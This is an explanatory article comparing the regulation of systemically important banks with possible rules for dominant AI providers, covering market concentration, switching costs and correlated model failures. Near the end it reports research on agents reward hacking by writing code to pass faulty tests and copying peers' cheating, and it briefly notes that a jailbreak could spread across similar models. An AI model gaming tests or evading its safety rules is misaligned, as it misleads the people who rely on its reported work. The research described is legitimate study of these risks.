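# Systemically important banks as a model for regulating dominant AI providers

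## What is a systemically important bank, and why compare AI providers with one?

A systemically important bank is a bank whose failure could disable much of the financial system and, through it, the wider economy. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments listed these banks and imposed stricter rules on them than on their smaller competitors. A listed bank has to hold more capital to absorb losses, show how it would fare in a severe recession, and write a plan for its own collapse. Since about 2020, lawyers, investors and politicians have asked whether large technology companies need similar rules. In 2026 the question is mostly about AI providers, meaning companies that other organisations depend on for AI models or the computing power to run them.

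### How a bank fails

The rules make sense only given the unusual way banks fund themselves. A bank borrows from depositors and other lenders, many of whom can ask for their money back at any time, and lends it out for years, often as thirty-year mortgages. Very little of the money belongs to the bank's owners. This small share, called capital, absorbs losses before depositors or other creditors lose anything.

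The international minimum is 3% of a bank's assets, according to the legal scholars Werbach and Zaring (2023), in *Systemically Important Technology*, and some countries ask for slightly more. They compare two companies, one with two cents of its own money behind every dollar of assets and one with four. Scaled up to 100, with a 3% fall in the value of the assets, the sums come out like this:

| | Bank with 2% capital | Bank with 4% capital |
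|---|---|---|
| Assets (loans and cash) | 100 | 100 |
| Owed to depositors and lenders | 98 | 96 |
| Capital | 2 | 4 |
| Assets after a 3% fall | 97 | 97 |
| Capital after the fall | −1 | 1 |

A 3% fall can happen without a catastrophe, for example if borrowers repay nothing on three loans in every hundred. The bank with less capital then has 97 and owes 98, so its owners have lost everything and its creditors are 1 short. The other bank has lost three quarters of its capital but can still pay everyone.

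A run can ruin a bank much faster than bad loans can, even if all its loans are good. Before any losses, the bank with 4 of capital in the earlier example might hold 10 in cash and 90 in loans. If a false rumour that it is insolvent leads depositors to ask for 30 of their 96, the bank pays out its cash and has to raise another 20 by selling loans quickly. If buyers offer only 80 cents on the dollar, it must sell loans worth 25. That leaves it with 65 in loans and 66 owed to the remaining depositors, so the sale has made the rumour true. Even a depositor who knew that the bank was sound before the run would have been wise to withdraw early, because the bank could not repay everyone in full after the sale.

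Two public backstops weaken this logic. Liner's *Understanding SIFIs*, a primer from the think tank Third Way, explains that deposit insurance, which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) runs in the United States, keeps savings safe when a bank fails and so removes the reason to run. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, also lends to banks that are short of cash but still solvent. Neither removes the risk for a very large bank, which depends heavily on deposits above the insurance limit and on loans from other financial firms. A bank that starts out only short of cash can also be insolvent by the end of the fire sale.

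### How "too big to fail" became a policy problem

Systemic risk is the risk that trouble at one firm, or a weakness many firms share, disables a whole system. Werbach and Zaring concede that the term has no precise definition, even in finance. A bank's failure matters to more than its owners and creditors because it can spread to other banks. Banks that lent to the failed one take losses, and they have little capital of their own to absorb them. The failed bank's hurried sales push down the price of loans, which hurts every bank with similar loans, including those that never dealt with it. Depositors elsewhere can't tell how sound their own bank is, so they may withdraw their money if it resembles the one that failed.

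A government that expects this has a strong reason to step in. BasisPoint Insight's *The Rise of Tech Companies and Global Financial Stability Risks* traces the phrase "too big to fail" to 1984, when US authorities rescued Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank, and guaranteed even deposits above the insurance limit. A congressman remarked that "we have a new kind of bank."

In 2008 the problem returned on a far larger scale, and the government's response was hard to predict from one firm to the next. It saved the insurer AIG and helped a stronger bank take over the investment bank Bear Stearns, but it let another investment bank, Lehman Brothers, go bankrupt, and panic spread through the financial system. Werbach and Zaring argue that officials compared the cost of rescuing Lehman with the direct losses from its bankruptcy, but left out the near-depression that followed. The core of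 the case for a separate layer of regulation is that neither a firm's managers nor a supervisor who looks only at that firm has a reason to count the damage to everyone else.

AIG was not a bank. Liner describes how its Financial Products division got into trouble by behaving like a trading firm. The government rescued American car makers in the same crisis because their collapse would have spread along their supply chains. So the idea that a firm outside banking might be too important to fail dates from the same time as the modern rules.

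The rescues calmed the markets. The Congressional Research Service, in *“Too Big to Fail” Financial Institutions* (2024), attributes the calm to confidence that no more large firms would fail. That confidence becomes a problem once the crisis has passed. Economists call it an implicit guarantee, which is investors' belief, without any legal promise, that the state will rescue a firm. The US government officially recognises no firm as too big to fail, to avoid suggesting that help would come. But the Congressional Research Service points out that today's policymakers cannot bind their successors, and investors know it.

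An implicit guarantee creates moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the losses. In the small balance sheet example, suppose the managers of the bank with 2 of capital can place a bet that is equally likely to gain 5 or lose 5. The bet is worth nothing on average, but the owners gain 5 if it succeeds and lose only their 2 if it fails, so to them it is worth 1.5 on average. The creditors bear an average loss of 1.5. Ordinarily they would charge more interest for this risk or take their money elsewhere, but creditors who expect a rescue have no reason to do either, and taxpayers bear the cost. With 4 of capital, the owners' average gain falls to 0.5, which is one argument for making banks hold more capital.

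### The tools that followed

Congress answered in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, while international bodies worked out common standards for the largest banks. Liner sums up the purpose as making failure less likely and making sure that firms which do go down "go down alone." Four tools carry most of the weight:

- Designation is an official decision that a named firm is systemic: the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, publishes a yearly list of global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), and in the United States the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a committee of regulators under the Treasury Secretary, can designate financial firms other than banks.
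- A capital surcharge is extra capital that a bank must hold because its failure would do more damage than another bank's, under a framework from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and regulators agree on standards, and the Federal Reserve applies a stricter version to American G-SIBs.
- A stress test is an exercise in which the Federal Reserve, or its counterpart elsewhere, estimates whether a bank would survive a severe hypothetical shock.
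- A living will is a bank's own plan for an orderly failure, which in the United States the Federal Reserve and the FDIC review.

American law uses a wider label, systemically important financial institution (SIFI), for banks and other financial firms whose failure could cause a crisis. Congress also gave the FDIC power to take over a failing firm and use emergency funding when ordinary bankruptcy could not contain the failure (Zhang, 2026).

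Regulators consider more than size when they put a bank on the G-SIB list. According to Liner, Bank of New York Mellon and State Street are on it because they hold assets for fund managers and insurers that could not quickly find another firm to do so. Regulators use the term "substitutability" for how quickly and fully a firm's customers could obtain the same service elsewhere. An AI provider begins to resemble these banks when its customers could not easily replace its service.

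### From banks to AI providers

The argument for comparing AI providers with banks is that a few providers serve a growing share of the economy, and if one failed, its customers might be unable to find a replacement in time. The failure might therefore be systemic, and governments might then adapt the tools they built for banks. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on how financial firms withstand disruption, describes a market in which a small number of companies offer foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build, and the infrastructure beneath those companies is even more concentrated. A fault in a widely used model would simultaneously affect every firm that relies on it.

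People began calling technology companies systemically important before anyone had a scheme for regulating them that way. Werbach and Zaring collect the early cases. A 2017 World Economic Forum report used the term "systemically important techs", though a co-author later described it as a play on words. In 2018 the financial analyst Karen Petrou said that the big technology platforms would already count as systemically important by the criteria for G-SIBs. After a former Amazon employee obtained the data of 106 million Capital One customers, which the bank stored on Amazon's cloud service, two members of Congress asked the Treasury to designate cloud providers as systemically important parts of the financial infrastructure, but the Treasury declined.

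In *What if Facebook goes down?*, Öhman and Aggarwal (2020) asked what a government should do if a company like Facebook closed. They proposed a category of "systemically important technological institutions". Companies in it would have to plan for failure, and a regulator could order a failing platform to keep essential services running or help move them to another company. They offered this as a starting point for debate and said that the analogy with banks had "evident limitations". Werbach and Zaring (2023) wanted Congress to create a designation for "systemically important network institutions" and a technology council modelled on FSOC. Their main examples were cloud computing, video calls and internet domain names, not AI models. They also complained, with some justification, that earlier writers had mostly used "systemically important" to mean large and in need of more regulation.

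AI companies became the main subject of the comparison soon afterwards. An opinion piece in West Hawaii Today, *We may face another ‘too big to fail’ scenario as AI labs go unchecked* (2024), applied the phrase to OpenAI, the chip maker Nvidia and a few others. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to regulate the large companies that develop the most powerful models, rather than individual models, and cited financial services and insurance as precedents.

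By 2026, investors and legislators were applying the bank label to AI companies. Greg Jensen of the hedge fund Bridgewater argued in September that regulators should treat the largest holders of AI computing power like systemically important banks. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes more narrowly that financial regulators designate foundation-model providers as critical third parties. These are suppliers to financial firms, and regulators oversee them directly because their failure could threaten financial stability. A bill from Senator Sanders's office would use the label for a quite different purpose, to place an excise tax on "systemically important AI companies".

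Another idea borrowed from finance has moved faster in Washington and is easy to confuse with this one. Lawfare reported in July 2026 on plans for a body that would set standards for companies developing frontier AI. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves under federal supervision. Designation as systemically important, by contrast, singles out particular firms because of the damage their failure would do.

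### Two questions that come apart

Whether AI providers are systemic and whether bank-style rules would help are separate questions, though much of the debate treats them as one. The first question itself has two sides.

In August 2026 Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, asked whether AI was becoming another sector that was too big to fail. The Next Web reported in *A Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming ‘too big to fail’* that he was worried about the scale and financing of the AI boom, because a slump could hurt lenders and investors throughout the economy. That November, Senator Adam Schiff wrote about the same kind of danger, calling it a "systemic risk to the economy" and saying that Congress must rule out a bailout (Schiff, 2026). *The AI Resilience Gap* is instead about customers who lose a service they cannot do without.

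An AI provider can become insolvent without its service stopping, or the reverse. If a provider went bankrupt and a new owner kept its models running, investors would lose money but customers would hardly notice. A profitable provider might still have a long outage or withdraw a product. In 2020, Öhman and Aggarwal thought Facebook was much more likely to close its main platform for commercial reasons than to go bankrupt, and they noted that the communities most dependent on it, in countries such as Laos, were among the least profitable to serve. Bank regulators watch mainly for insolvency, but a regulator of AI providers would have to watch for service failures that don't appear in a provider's accounts.

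Even if some AI providers are systemically important, the tools used to regulate banks would not necessarily work on them. Capital absorbs financial losses, but it can't bring a broken model back online. Werbach and Zaring accept that no single measure does for technology companies what capital does for banks. Each tool can still be judged separately. A plan for moving customers to another supplier, for example, might be worth having even for a provider whose collapse the economy could survive.

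The United States has already tried to extend these rules to financial firms other than banks, and the attempt went badly. In 2013 and 2014 FSOC designated three insurers and one lender as SIFIs. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Federal Reserve never finished writing the stricter requirements for them, amid criticism that rules designed for banks could not be adapted to other kinds of business, and by 2018 none of the four was still designated. FSOC proposed guidance in March 2026 that would make it nearly impossible to bring such firms under the Federal Reserve's supervision again, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Shift on Nonbank Risks Hailed by Asset Managers, Insurers* (2026).

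## How concentrated are AI providers, and how easily can users switch?

As with banks, size alone does not make an AI provider systemic if its customers can easily switch to another. Market shares are therefore only part of the evidence, and they differ considerably across chips, computing power, cloud services and AI models.

### Chips and computing power

AI models run on specialised chips, and Nvidia sells most of them. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design their own, so buyers have some choice. But Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all rely on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, to make their most advanced chips. Buyers could in time move to Google's chips if Nvidia's latest had a flaw, but if an earthquake stopped TSMC's factories, all four companies would run short.

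The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. It found that Google had the most, because of the chips it designs itself, and that Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the top American owners.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates these figures from chip makers' sales, companies' disclosures and outside analysts' reports, and leaves out chips smuggled into China. To add up different chips, it converts them into equivalent Nvidia H100s based on peak operations per second. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100s.

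The ownership figures assign a rented chip to the cloud company that owns it, which hides the best-known AI companies almost completely. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates separately how much computing power five frontier developers were using in December 2025, for research and training as well as for serving customers:

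| Developer | Median estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges are too wide to say whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind was ahead. Even OpenAI used only about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power, and Epoch AI thinks all five developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest is used for less visible work, such as choosing advertisements for Google and Meta.

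Renting computing power creates dependencies that a customer may not notice. A company that uses Google's Gemini models and keeps Anthropic's Claude as a backup has contracts with two developers, but both models may be running on Google's hardware. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer SpaceXAI, rents computing power to Anthropic and Google, so some developers rent from their rivals.

### Cloud services

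*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports figures from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, for what businesses spend on cloud infrastructure of all kinds, including ordinary websites and databases. The market reached $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon Web Services had 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. Amazon had lost three percentage points in a year and Google had gained three, so the top three's combined share barely changed, falling from 62% to 61%. Oracle and Alibaba had 4% each.

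SpaceX, with 3%, and Anthropic, with 2%, entered Synergy's top ten for the first time. Anthropic's entry adds less competition than it seems to, because Anthropic rents most of its hardware from Amazon and Google and so pays them part of the revenue that Synergy counts as Anthropic's. A customer who left Amazon's cloud to buy directly from Anthropic might still depend on an Amazon data centre.

### Which models people use

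The best figures on American businesses come from Ramp, a company that handles corporate cards and invoices. It counts a business as a user if it paid an AI company anything during the month. Its sample includes more than 85,000 businesses (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). In October 2026, 44.8% of them paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). Ramp probably undercounts Google, since many companies get Gemini with Google's office software and don't pay for it separately.

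The median of these businesses spent $16.32 per employee in October, while the top 1% spent a median of $10,200. That top 1% provides about 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses, and is largely made up of technology, finance and technical services companies backed by venture capital. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. So at present, the sudden loss of a model would mostly affect people who write software, and would severely disrupt a small group of companies.

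Investors have also published surveys, which deserve more caution. *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025) surveyed more than 150 technical leaders for the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. Anthropic had 32% of enterprise use, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%, according to National Law Review's *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI*. The venture firm a16z later surveyed 100 chief information officers at very large companies, and EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* reports that OpenAI took 56% of their spending on models. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and a16z in OpenAI, and each survey put the investor's own company first. The samples differed enough to explain this without bias, but neither survey is a good basis for regulation.

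The consumer figures disagree even more. Qué!'s *El mapa de la IA cambia en un año* (2026) published Similarweb data in October that gave ChatGPT 56.4% of web traffic to AI chatbots. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports a higher share for September, across six chatbots, from an estimate that also counts phone apps. Hale's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) had already put ChatGPT under half in June, so it must have used a different way of counting. ChatGPT is clearly the largest, but whether a rule for chatbots with more than 60% of the market applied to it would depend on whether the regulator counted phone apps.

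### When a service stops

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic is complying with a government order*). Anthropic took both models offline. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) appeared shortly after midnight, Washington time, so customers had at most a day's warning. American customers lost access too, presumably because Anthropic could not quickly check every user's nationality. Access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

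The order named only two models, so the easiest fallback was an older Claude model, which would have been enough for routine work. But a customer whose product depended on something only Fable 5 could do had to accept worse results or try a rival.

Ramp's data suggest that few businesses left Anthropic for good. The share of businesses paying Anthropic rose from 34.4% in April to 44.8% in October, despite nearly three weeks without its best models. But the data wouldn't show whether a company that kept paying Anthropic had sent its hardest work to OpenAI during those weeks, so they don't measure how much work was moved or postponed.

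Technical outages are usually shorter, but they give even less warning. In June 2025 ChatGPT returned errors to many users for more than ten hours. OpenAI blamed a routine software update that had disconnected many of its cloud servers from the network. Anyone who only needed a chatbot could open another one, but a business whose software called OpenAI's models directly needed an alternative already in place.

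Access to several AI models does not protect a service when the cloud infrastructure it runs on fails. On 20 October 2025, a failure at Amazon Web Services' data centres in Northern Virginia disrupted websites and apps around the world for much of the day. It also took down Perplexity, an AI search company that offers models from several developers. Perplexity would have needed another data centre to stay online.

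### How often customers switch

Many businesses already pay more than one AI company. Among Ramp's businesses, the share paying Anthropic and the share paying OpenAI add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% pay for any AI. At least 28.6% must therefore pay both, which is at least half of those that pay either. Kharazian's earlier update, *Anthropic's breakout month*, put the overlap at 16% of businesses, up from 8% a year before.

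This is encouraging, but a company that pays two providers doesn't necessarily have a backup. Kharazian's explanation is that engineers may prefer one model while the sales team uses another. If the engineers' model fails, the sales team's subscription doesn't automatically keep their software running. But the company already has an account with the other provider and has probably done its legal and security checks, which could save days.

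Sources agree less on how hard it is to switch. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) describes switching costs as minimal, far lower than for replacing a customer database or personnel system, and reports that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI vendor. In Menlo's survey from the previous year, only 11% of teams had changed provider in twelve months, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same provider and 23% had changed nothing. a16z reports that switching costs are rising, and that many of OpenAI's customers still run older models because these work well enough.

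Some of the gap must come from the different samples and dates. All of these figures also describe voluntary moves, which a company can spread over months. A firm that moved to Anthropic between January and March might not have been able to switch on the day of an outage.

Software can switch models automatically. A router sits between a company's application and several models, and if the first model returns an error, it sends the same request to the second. The switch takes seconds, but only if someone has already checked that the second model gives acceptable answers, which is slow. Instructions refined over months for one model may work less well on another. This matters most for AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, because an early mistake by a slightly worse model can ruin the later steps.

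Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and its developer can't switch off a copy that a customer already holds. An order like the one Anthropic received would not have stopped such a copy from working. But the customer still needs chips to run it, and many would have to rent them from the same few cloud providers.

Businesses mostly used closed models in mid-2025, when those models handled 87% of the workloads in Menlo's survey. Demand for open models has since grown. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* lists platforms that run cheap open models among its fastest-growing vendors. But Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that the use of Chinese models had not visibly reduced the number of businesses paying OpenAI or Anthropic.

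A better sign of substitutability is how much work no longer needs the best models. Frontier models' share of usage fell from about 53% in early August 2026 to 45% in September, according to Ramp data in Fortune (2026), so more than half of usage went to cheaper models, which are generally easier to replace. Frontier models still accounted for 69.5% of spending in October because they cost more.

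### Whether rivals would have room

Even a customer whose software can redirect requests perfectly can switch only if another provider has spare chips. Suppose a provider that handles 30% of all requests fails, and its rivals, which handle the other 70%, are already using 85% of their capacity. If the total load is 100 units, the rivals' full capacity is 70 ÷ 0.85, or about 82 units. They could take on about 12 more units, or 41% of the displaced load, and the other 18 would go unserved.

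The rivals would need a capacity of 100 to take on all 30 units, so 30% of their chips would sit idle in normal times. Few companies would choose to leave such expensive equipment unused. Spare capacity may be tight in practice. VentureBeat (2026) named a shortage of computing power among the main threats to Anthropic's position in May. The rivals would also have to decide whom to serve first, and they would presumably favour existing customers. A company that had already been paying two providers would be better placed than one that signed up during the crisis.

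The example leaves out the chips that rivals use for research, which they could switch to serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 about evenly between the two uses. If the rivals in the example had the same split, they would have another 82 units' worth of chips doing research, and about a fifth of these would cover the shortfall. Converting the chips would take time, and the rivals would have to interrupt their own research to help a competitor's customers, though high prices might persuade them to do it.

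The type of failure also matters. If a developer went bankrupt or had to withdraw its models, the chips it rented would still be in working data centres, and a rival could in principle lease them. In a cloud outage, the chips would be unusable until the cloud company fixed the fault.

### Who can switch in minutes

Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters can switch to another almost at once and lose little except saved conversations. A business can switch nearly as quickly if it has a router and has already tested a second model. For programmers, Ramp says OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, can do the same tasks as Anthropic's more cheaply, with minimal cost to switch. Engineers account for most business spending on AI, so the heaviest users are individually among those who can switch most easily. But they would all switch at the same time and run into the capacity limit.

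Switching is harder in customer service. Its share of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department rose from 0.8% in June 2026 to 13.3% in October, and Kharazian suspects that chatbots are the reason. A company that lets a chatbot answer customers unsupervised would need several days of tests to replace the model safely. At companies that use AI through Microsoft's or Google's office software, an employee can open ChatGPT in a browser, but it can't search the company's files until someone connects it to them. Organisations that need a regulator's or an internal committee's approval for each new model may take weeks to switch.

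AI developers, which rent computing power from cloud companies, are the customers least able to switch providers. At the end of 2025, Anthropic was using nearly twice as much computing power as SpaceXAI. If it lost access to Amazon's and Google's data centres, probably no other cloud company would have that much to spare, and Anthropic would have to adapt some of its software to different chips. Its own customers could switch to another company's models long before it found new hardware.

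## How could one provider's failure spread?

A failing bank can harm other banks directly, through unpaid debts, fire sales and runs on similar banks. Banks that share a weakness can also fail together, even if none of them harms the others. If they have all lent heavily to home buyers in one region, a fall in house prices there hurts them all at once. For users of AI models, a shared weakness is probably a bigger danger than losses that pass from firm to firm, which matter more to the investors and lenders who finance AI companies.

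### When links between banks help

Economists long disagreed about whether banks make the financial system safer by lending widely to one another. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) showed that this depends on the size of the shock. In the paper's model, each bank must pay depositors and similar creditors before it repays other banks. A bank that runs short has to sell its investments early, at a loss. If that doesn't raise enough, it defaults on the other banks, which may then default too.

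Suppose there are five banks, each with capital of 3, and one of them loses 8. Its capital absorbs 3 and its creditors lose the other 5. If it borrowed from only one bank, that bank fails too and passes a loss of 2 to its own lender, which survives. If it borrowed equally from the other four, each loses 1.25 and none of them fails.

Now suppose the first bank loses 23, and it owes the other four banks enough that 20 of the loss falls on them. Even split four ways, this is a loss of 5 each, so all five banks fail. If the banks had instead formed two groups with no lending between them, the losses would have stayed within one group, and its depositors would have borne more of them.

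The general result is that dense links absorb small shocks and transmit large ones. Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England had suggested that such networks may be "robust-yet-fragile", a phrase Acemoglu and colleagues borrow. A long calm period is therefore weak evidence of how a dense network would cope with a much larger loss.

Most users of an AI model haven't lent money to its provider, so its default can't hurt them in this way. They are more like manufacturers that depend on a supplier. Acemoglu and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work on supply chains, in which the risk of a large downturn depended on how unequal the links were, not on how many there were. The risk was higher when many firms relied on a few, which describes the AI market much better than a network of loans does.

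### One model, many users

A common-mode failure is the simultaneous failure of many systems because they share a component or a flaw. Take 100 hospitals that each use an AI system which fails on 1% of days. They might have 100 separate systems that fail independently, or they might all use the same one:

| | Separate systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
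| Days with no failures | 37% | 99% |
| Days with ten or more failures | about 1 in 13 million | 1 in 100 |
| Days when all 100 fail | practically never | 1 in 100 |

A hospital has no reason to prefer either arrangement for itself, since its own system fails three or four days a year in both. The difference matters only when hospitals help each other. Suppose the working hospitals can take the patients of up to five failed ones. With separate systems, more than five fail on the same day about once in five years, and then usually just six. With the shared system, all 100 fail together on three or four days every year, and none can take another's patients.

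The example exaggerates in two ways. Hospitals whose staff can manage for a day without AI would lose much less. And a hundred real systems would not be fully independent, because they would share electricity grids, operating systems and cloud data centres. A shared system might also fail less often, since a provider with 100 customers can spend more on testing than any single hospital can. But in this example, it would have to fail no more than about once in 450 years to leave as few hospitals without help, on average, as the separate systems do.

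A model's wrong answers are harder to notice than an outage and may do damage for months before anyone catches them. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) gives the example of a model that reads claim files and mistakes a threat of legal action for a lawsuit already filed. If several insurers use it, they all misjudge their likely costs in the same direction. Buying from different software vendors doesn't help if the vendors have built on the same model. Even an improvement to the model could lead several insurers to change their reserves or coverage at the same time.

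Financial firms that use the same technology could face shared risks even when they use it for different purposes, according to European Central Bank (ECB) research reported in EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). A bank that uses a model to detect fraud and an asset manager that uses the same model to choose investments may not think they have anything in common.

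*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on how insurers could cover AI agents, treats a flaw at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google as a single point of failure for every application built on that company's models. It also notes that each provider keeps several families of models, which fail in different ways, so a flaw in one need not affect all of the provider's customers. Repairs also spread quickly, because every customer that adopts the corrected version of a shared model benefits, whereas 100 separate systems might need 100 separate repairs.

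Sharing a model can make decisions worse even when the model works as intended. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled two firms that take turns, in random order, hiring one person each from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use an algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, each firm can do better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, even though the firms would hire better people on average if neither used it.

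For example, suppose only one of three applicants is good. Each firm's own ranking puts that person first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 67% of the time. When a ranking is wrong, the good applicant is equally likely to be second or third. If both firms use their own rankings, one of them hires the good applicant 88% of the time, because the second firm can correct the first firm's mistake. If both use the algorithm, the figure falls to 83.5%, because the second firm relies on the same mistaken ranking. Even so, neither firm can gain by being the only one to return to its own judgement.

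The loss disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough. At 80% accuracy, one of the two firms would hire the good applicant 90% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on how much a related hiring market can lose, and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem is a good reason not to assume that a more accurate model always improves the whole market, but it doesn't show that the losses would be large.

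### Different providers, same mistakes

Using models from different companies protects against a shared flaw only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. The evidence so far suggests that their mistakes overlap.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. In a larger dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

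Using models from different companies reduced the overlap in errors only slightly. Other things being equal, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 7 percentage points more often in the larger set and 2 points more often in the smaller one. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they had different makers and designs. Part of the agreement may come from questions with one especially plausible wrong option or a mistake in the official answers, either of which would lead good models to the same answer.

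Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with real résumés. Twenty firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 75% if all the firms had used one model and 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Using different models therefore helped a great deal, but much less than unrelated rankings would have. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of the shared rejections were mistakes.

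Models' errors seem to overlap even more in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were known, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These correlations may partly reflect the questions rather than shared flaws, because an event that surprises everyone produces a large error for every forecaster. Three people who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any flaw. Some of the outcomes may also have been in the models' training data.

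Agents that carry out whole tasks also tend to fail together. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) measured how often two agents broke the requirements of the same task. The association was weakest between agents from different vendors that worked separately, but even then the odds that one failed were about 18.5 times as high when the other had failed. At that ratio, an agent that fails on 5% of the tasks the other completes would fail on about 49% of the tasks where the other fails. Some association would arise even between unrelated systems because some tasks are harder than others, but those harder tasks are also where a customer most needs a backup agent.

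A formula shows why adding more models can't remove a shared error. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give the variance of the average error of N models as

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / N

where σ² is the variance of a single model's error and ρ is the average correlation between two models' errors. The second part shrinks towards zero as N grows, but the first part stays the same however many models there are.

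One study tested seven models in 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of each model's trades that the gap between price and true value didn't explain. The variance of this part was 0.021 for a single model, and averaging across any number of such models could not have brought it below 0.010, so diversification could remove only about half of it. The unexplained parts were more strongly correlated between more capable models, while having the same provider made no significant difference. The 21 pairs compared came from only seven models and overlap heavily, so the evidence is weaker than the number of pairs suggests.

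Correlated models aren't always harmful. Ross and colleagues also simulated markets for a single asset, and AI traders brought its price closer to its true value than random traders did. In another test, they gave every AI trader the same false commentary claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were AI, the pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. This was close to a worst case, because each simulated market used only one AI model and the commentary told the traders to act on the lower value.

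A firm can't assume that a backup model is independent just because a different company made it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that auditors should compare how models behave and then check whether the comparison predicts joint failures. A second provider still helps during an outage if its own service is running, but it helps much less against a mistake that both models make.

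Attackers can exploit the same similarities. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) warns that a jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's safety rules) might work on similar systems at several companies before any of them had finished its own review. Mehta compares this with the risks that built up across banks before 2008, when supervisors focused on the soundness of individual firms.

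### Agents that copy each other

In a bank run, depositors copy one another. AI agents that work in groups can also pick up behaviour from each other, even when nobody has changed the underlying model.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each included a faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test, and Vaid counted doing so as cheating. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report the fault.

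The largest of the 17 experiments used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent worked on one problem for five rounds and saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Three rounds after the first exposure, 30% of agents were cheating when the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% when the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test.

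Those percentages alone don't prove that agents copied one another, since cheating might have clustered for some other reason. Smaller experiments, in which Vaid controlled what agents saw, provide much stronger evidence of copying. When agents saw that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

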